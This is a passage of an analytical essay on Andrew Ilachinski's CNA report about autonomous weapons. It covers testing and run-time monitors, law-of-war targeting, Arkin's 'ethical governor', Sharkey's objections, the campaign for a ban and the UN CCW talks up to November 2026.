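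Such surprises also occur in crewed aircraft, not only in autonomous systems. In a footnote, Ilachinski recalls that the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down in 2007 as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Software tests had missed the fault.

### What incomplete testing can assure

Nobody can test every state of a fighter's ordinary software either, so the argument from sheer numbers would count against many systems that armed forces already use. Testers deal with this by sampling. If a weapon has a fixed probability *p* of failing on each mission, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is

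*(1 − p)ⁿ*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, regardless of how many possible states the system has.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real missions. An enemy who studies the weapon will look for the rare conditions in which it fails and create them on purpose, so a fault that never appeared in 3,000 trials could appear on every mission. This makes "adaptive adversaries" the hardest of the directive's phrases to satisfy. Ilachinski's emphasis on the number of states somewhat obscures this difficulty.

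Simulation can provide millions of inexpensive trials, some against a simulated enemy that adapts, but the results are only as reliable as the model. Ilachinski, who spent much of his career on agent-based models, calls the methods for validating them "less than satisfactory, at best".

Limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate also helps, by making the trials more representative of its use. Tests in a desert are good evidence of how it will perform in an hour's search over similar desert, but poor evidence of how it will perform over a month in a city.

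The working group's most promising proposal was a run-time monitor, a simpler mechanism that keeps the weapon within permitted, predictable behaviours while it operates. Testers could then concentrate on proving that the monitor works. A monitor might, for instance, prevent a warhead from arming outside a marked area or after a set time. But it can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can easily check a clock, but to block attacks on civilians it would have to recognise them, and testing that ability would be about as hard as testing the weapon's own targeting software.

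The group also wanted testing throughout development. Under the usual method, engineers fix the requirements at the start and test against them at the end, with no provision for adding a requirement after a milestone has passed. The group proposed writing requirements in mathematical form where possible, checking at every stage of design, and keeping records that later tests could reuse. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) similarly recommended establishing trustworthiness during design and giving people a way to tell whether a deployed system is still within its "envelope of competence".

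Ilachinski cited an estimate that testing critical software for conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it, and he expected testing autonomous systems to cost at least as much.

Whether the directive demanded the impossible depends partly on its wording. Under the 2012 text, tests and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, which no sample of trials can do. Under other clauses, developers need only minimise failures and test to a "sufficient standard". Ilachinski was right that existing practice fell short, and the working group agreed with him. His case that better practice could never meet the directive's demands was weaker, at least if those demands are read in light of the milder clauses.

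### Turning risks into questions

A later CNA study, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), looked for a practical way to apply the Pentagon's policies. It collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, phrased each as a question, and sorted the questions into 13 groups. The groups cover matters such as command and control, legal accountability, audit logs and the presence of protected people.

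Buyers can turn a question into a contract requirement that the supplier must show it has met. Commanders can use the same questions as a checklist before an operation. One group of questions is about whether tests represented the intended environment as fully as practicable. Another is about whether a mission's length and area would invalidate the earlier risk assessment, which gives a commander a reason to keep the weapon within the conditions it was tested in.

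The list makes it harder to forget a known risk, but it can't include a failure that nobody has thought of. A contract requirement is no use without a test that can show whether the supplier has met it. Stumborg and colleagues add that by the end of 2021, nine years after the directive appeared, nobody had put forward a weapon that needed senior review. The directive's reviewers had therefore not yet judged test evidence for the kind of weapon that most worried Ilachinski.

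### The test rules since 2023

The Department of Defense resolved part of the conflict in 2023 by lowering the standard when it reissued the directive. Tests and training must now give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the 2012 text said "ensure". The 2023 text also describes adaptive adversaries as those who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers need not prepare for every conceivable one. Sampling, simulation and limits on use can meet this standard.

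The department also came closer to the recertification Ilachinski wanted. Officials must arrange monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or its operational environment call for more tests, whereas the 2012 rule on retesting covered only changes to the system. A drone that moves from desert to city may now need new tests even if its software stays the same. But retesting depends on someone noticing a change, while Ilachinski wanted the timing to depend on how much experience a learning system had built up.

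The directive only partly addresses Ilachinski's concerns about unpredictability and trust. It requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to set standards for collecting data on fielded weapons, which may reveal behaviour that trials missed, but only once the weapons are in use. Controls should show operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. Developers must also use appropriate technologies that the relevant staff can audit and explain. If the trade-off between performance and understanding were as strict as Ilachinski claimed, the most capable AI could never meet that last requirement.

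The directive leaves much of the detail to other officials. The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI in these weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements and the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive gives no figures for those thresholds, which affect how much testing a weapon needs. Three thousand trials without a failure would be ample if the Pentagon accepted one failure in 100 missions, but far too few if it accepted only one in a million.

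## How he presented the legal and ethical dispute

A weapon can pass every test and still be illegal or wrong to use. Ilachinski covers the legal and ethical dispute over autonomous weapons in about 20 pages, mostly by summarising other people's arguments.

### Writing the law of war into software

Ilachinski begins with the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which runs to more than 1,200 pages. According to the manual, the law of war doesn't specifically restrict autonomy in weapons, and autonomy can even help troops obey it. A homing munition, for instance, may hit a military target with less risk to people nearby. The general rules on weapons still apply, and Ilachinski sets out four principles behind them:

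- Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires.
- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Humanity forbids weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering.

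He argues that all four are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because each would require engineers to write a qualitative judgment into software. His main example is the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duty of distinction.

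A tank meets this definition in almost any battle. A school or hospital is obviously civilian when a war starts, but it can become a military objective for reasons that nobody can list in advance. If soldiers put a mortar on a school roof, software may recognise the mortar, but it would also have to work out whether the crew is still there, whether children are inside, and whether the mortar still threatens anyone.

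Under the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a school is civilian must also presume that it is. A weapon would therefore have to detect when its classification of a building was uncertain. In a different chapter, Ilachinski gives a reason to doubt that it would. Researchers had produced images that looked like static to people but that advanced classifiers labelled as a lion with 99.99% confidence.

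His argument is strong for distinction and proportionality but weaker for humanity. Reviewers can assess what injuries a warhead causes before anyone fires it, so the software doesn't have to judge that part of the principle. He also assumes that the weapon must make these judgments itself, although a commander can make many of them before launch, as in an attack on warships in an empty stretch of sea. The problem he describes arises when a weapon operates where the facts may change after launch, such as in a town.

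### AI in targeting since 2017

Ilachinski wrote in 2017 that AI could recognise known types of military equipment, but that the reasoning needed for qualitative judgments in cluttered surroundings was "currently beyond reach". This was fair at the time but is now out of date. A current language model can read a description of the school with the mortar and discuss in detail how the law applies.

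Armed forces have also brought AI much further into targeting. In 2018 the Pentagon's Project Maven scanned drone video and suggested whether objects were people, buildings or vehicles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela (Operation Absolute Resolve) and in the Iran war.

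These reports are evidence that commanders find AI useful, but they don't show that a weapon could apply the law by itself. Describing the school correctly is a large part of the problem, and a weapon might have to do it from a few seconds of poor video while an enemy tried to deceive it.

ARI argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military uses, rather than autonomy itself. If a model proposes 100 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them, the officer has 36 seconds for each, so the model may end up making most of the judgments. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. Ilachinski's legal discussion is about machines that replace the human decision, so it largely misses cases where a person still approves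 the targets but the model makes most of the judgments.

### Programming ethics

Ilachinski regards ethics as a further set of constraints on a machine that is already hard to predict. He describes two ways to build them in, which he takes from a 2008 report for the Navy by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney. Engineers can write rules (top down) or reward good behaviour in training until the machine learns it (bottom up).

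The top-down approach raises the question of which rules to choose. Deontologists want the machine to obey certain rules whatever happens. Consequentialists accept breaking a rule if the outcome is good, but a machine can't calculate every outcome of every action.

Ilachinski uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show how rules fail. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Someone could get around it by dividing a harmful task among several robots so that none of them recognised the harm. Without the clause about inaction, a robot could start something dangerous, knowing it could prevent the harm, and then do nothing.

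Ilachinski concludes that even rule-based ethics, the preferred method, may yield a machine that follows its rules perfectly and still does harm (p. 218). He adds that, at worst, the rules may be so ambiguous that nobody can use the machine in operations.

Asimov's laws are a poor test of this, since no weapon could obey the first one. A more realistic case is an enemy who learns that a weapon never fires near schools, and so parks rocket launchers beside them. The rule may still be right, because the same tactic works against soldiers who obey the law. Ilachinski's warning is sound, but it also applies to written orders for people. His preference for rules is also out of date, because developers now shape the behaviour of advanced AI largely through training. Training avoids the need to write down every rule, but makes it harder to check which rules the machine has learned.

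### Arkin's case for ethical machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. According to Business Insider's *The Moral Implications Of Robots That Kill*, he expects them to be more ethical than people, though not perfectly ethical.

Arkin's evidence about people comes from a November 2006 report by the Army surgeon general's Mental Health Advisory Team on troops in Iraq. Ilachinski repeats five of its findings:

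- About 10% of soldiers reported mistreating noncombatants.
- Fewer than half of soldiers agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.
- Fewer than half of soldiers and marines would report a team member for unethical behaviour.
- Only 43% of soldiers and 30% of marines would report a unit member for needlessly damaging or destroying private property.
- Combat experience, especially the loss of a team member, was associated with more ethical violations.

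Ilachinski introduces all five findings as specific breaches of ethics, but three of them are about attitudes or what troops said they would do. Only the 10% figure measures how many troops admitted to misconduct. The findings are still troubling, and they undermine any argument that assumes soldiers always behave well, but they don't show how well a robot would do.

Arkin argues that engineers could build robots that fight more ethically than people. A robot would feel no anger or fear, could combine more information than a person, and could report abuses by the soldiers beside it. Because it wouldn't need to protect itself, it could wait for an approaching car to stop at a checkpoint, where a soldier may have two seconds to decide whether the car carries a bomb. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney also thought that machines without emotions could fight more ethically, though they warned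 about the risks of autonomous ones.

The checkpoint is Arkin's best example, but it supports removing the soldier from danger more than it supports autonomy, because a person operating the robot from a safe distance can also wait for the car to stop. Justifying autonomy requires something more, such as a situation in which the radio link fails or the operator is too slow.

Arkin compares such weapons to driverless cars, which people accept despite some crashes because human drivers are so dangerous. But regulators can count crashes per mile on ordinary roads, and other drivers rarely try to fool the car. Armies have much less data, and their opponents will try to deceive the weapon.

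The total harm also depends on the number of attacks, not just the rate of mistakes. If robots halved civilian deaths per attack but governments launched three times as many attacks because their own troops were safe, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

### The "ethical governor"

Arkin's "ethical governor" is an algorithm that would check each attack before the weapon fired. It has two steps:

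1. The governor uses sensor data to check whether the law of war or the rules of engagement prohibit the attack. If they do, the weapon can't fire. If they don't, it may go ahead only if its orders require it to attack that target. Every answer is yes or no.
2. The governor tests proportionality by giving statistical weights to the relevant criteria. It checks whether the attack meets all the ethical constraints and minimises collateral damage in relation to the military need.

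For example, if a weapon found an enemy tank beside a clinic, the first step would confirm that it was a tank and that the orders covered it. The second would weigh the tank's importance against the likely harm to patients, and could block the attack.

The governor's decisions can be only as reliable as the information it gets. Suppose a sensor correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians in a district where one adult in 100 is a fighter. Among 10,000 adults, it would flag 95 of the 100 fighters, but also 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Fewer than one in six of the people it flagged would be fighters, which a yes-or-no answer in the first step would not show.

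The second step has a different weakness, because someone has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify, and the law gives no number. Arkin himself said it was too early to tell whether the governor could achieve effective compliance. William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, reviewed the proposal in light of software engineering practice, ethics and law. He concluded that nobody should develop or deploy fully autonomous robots able to kill.

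### Sharkey's objection

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey objects that a robot given rules of ethics "won't really care" and will simply follow its designer's idea of ethics. Ilachinski infers that such a robot could never be free of bias or follow a universal standard.

Arkin's argument is about conduct, so this doesn't defeat it. A civilian spared by a robot is just as safe whether or not the robot cares. Soldiers also follow rules that other people wrote. But a soldier can refuse a plainly wrong order even in a situation nobody foresaw, and a robot that has only its designer's rules may be unable to. A designer's mistake would also affect every copy of the weapon.

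Sharkey (2012) argues that battlefield robots differ from earlier weapons that killed at a distance. A cruise missile has a single purpose, whereas a robot can carry several weapons, and nobody has to decide in advance how to use it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter in a defence education volume, takes the opposite view. It places AI in a long line of technologies, including artillery and strategic bombing, that moved people away from the harm they caused, and argues that AI intensifies old moral problems without changing their structure.

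Sharkey's distinction matters when assigning responsibility. If an officer chooses a missile's target, it is fairly clear who made the decision, but if a robot chooses among several uses of force after launch, the officer may not have foreseen the one that killed someone. Arkin would hold policymakers, soldiers, industrialists and scientists accountable for illegal use, but with so many people involved, each could blame another.

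### The campaign for a ban

Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The committee called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous robots, partly because such robots might make it easier to start a war. Another founder, Peter Asaro, said that such robots fundamentally change "the requirements for human responsibility in making decisions to kill", according to Stanford CIS's *'The Point of No Return'*.

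The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch and Article 36, began in London in April 2013. Its founders drew on earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

In July 2015, more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and by December 2016 it had over 20,000 signatures. The signatories argued that if any major power pushed ahead with these weapons, an arms race was almost inevitable. They also argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and spread everywhere, like the Kalashnikov rifle.

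Ilachinski says the letter matters mainly because of who signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Nils Nilsson, whose definition of AI he uses. But the signers knew a lot about what engineers could build and had no special authority on arms control, so the letter's argument about cheap weapons deserves more weight than their names. The letter called for a ban only on "offensive" weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would not cover defensive guns like the Phalanx.

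In its 2016 document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and listed 11 issues. One is that autonomous weapons suit secret, untraceable attacks. Another is that opposing weapons could react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people could follow. Making the weapons better at recognising civilians would not solve either problem.

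Opponents of a ban doubt that others would obey it. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons*, quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who warned in 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that holding back would put the United States at a fundamental disadvantage. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in software. Ilachinski does not discuss verification in his pages on the ban, though the difficulty of verifying compliance is one of the best arguments against a ban.

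The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* reported that even advocates of autonomous weapons thought the technology was not yet selective enough to deploy, but wanted development to continue, partly to strengthen their position in arms control talks.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of experts. Ilachinski writes that 123 nations "voted" for the group, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

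Work (2021) explained in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that governments agreed in 2019 that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but still had no agreed definition of LAWS.

Pressure for a treaty grew in 2026. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted a draft treaty text in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

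The CCW's review conference ended on November 21 with an agreement that gives governments two years to develop rules but leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which disappointed human rights groups. One diplomat from a country that favours new laws also called the outcome disappointing, but told Reuters that it "could have been much worse".

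### What limits would cost

Ilachinski endorses neither a ban nor Arkin's case for ethical machines. Others who wrote for the military were less neutral. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), a Naval War College paper, Army major Del Re argued for taking the human out of the loop. Caton, in the Army War College survey that Ilachinski cites, wanted human judgment and control to temper the design and use of autonomous weapons.

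Ilachinski's press remarks do little to clarify his own view. CNA records that the outlet Scout quoted him on August 24, 2017, in an article titled "Should Autonomous Robots Be Able to Kill on Their Own?", but does not reproduce the quote. It does quote his prediction that October that AI would affect human culture more than anything in history, but that remark is about AI in general and doesn't address whether robots should be able to kill on their own.

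His tenth and last recommendation is to explore the "operational implications of ethical concerns". He wants analysts to examine the campaigners' arguments about accountability, legality and liability, and to study how a ban or other limits might constrain US missions and the development of autonomous systems.

This is a sensible way to interest military planners in an ethical dispute. They can't dismiss a possible treaty as philosophy if it might take away a weapon they are counting on. A cost study could also identify limits the Pentagon could easily accept. The terms of any new rules are still undecided, so such a study would be as useful now as in 2017.

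But the recommendation covers only the missions that US forces would lose under a ban. An international ban would also restrict other countries that joined and complied, so analysts who count only those losses will miss the attacks that US forces would no longer face. A fair study would compare at least three situations: both sides have the weapons, neither side has them, and only the side that ignores the ban has them. Ilachinski reports the open letter's warning about cheap weapons spreading everywhere, but he doesn't ask analysts to estimate how much that would harm the United States.

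The recommendation also covers civilian deaths only under questions of law and liability, not as a separate concern. Ilachinski gives little attention to the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone is an affront to human dignity, even if it chooses the right target. Better sensors or a study of missions can't resolve that objection.

CNA's later work came closer to measuring harm to civilians. In March 2018, CNA (2018) recommended that the UN talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. That August, Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) compared common fears about military AI with the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire. He judged the real risk behind the common fears to be low, because they were based on mistaken views of the technology or left out the wider process in which armed forces use weapons.

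Lewis illustrated this with the oil company BP. Its chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups for safety, and three years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis wanted governments to look for the more serious risks, such as poor testing, training or operating procedures.

The analogy also counts against his reassurance, because Deepwater Horizon was a rare disaster that might not have been predictable from years of routine safety figures, and runaway escalation between autonomous weapons could be similar. Lewis was more far-sighted about targeting. He warned that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque, as in "signature strikes", in which forces attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. That danger exists even if a person approves every attack, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not remove it.
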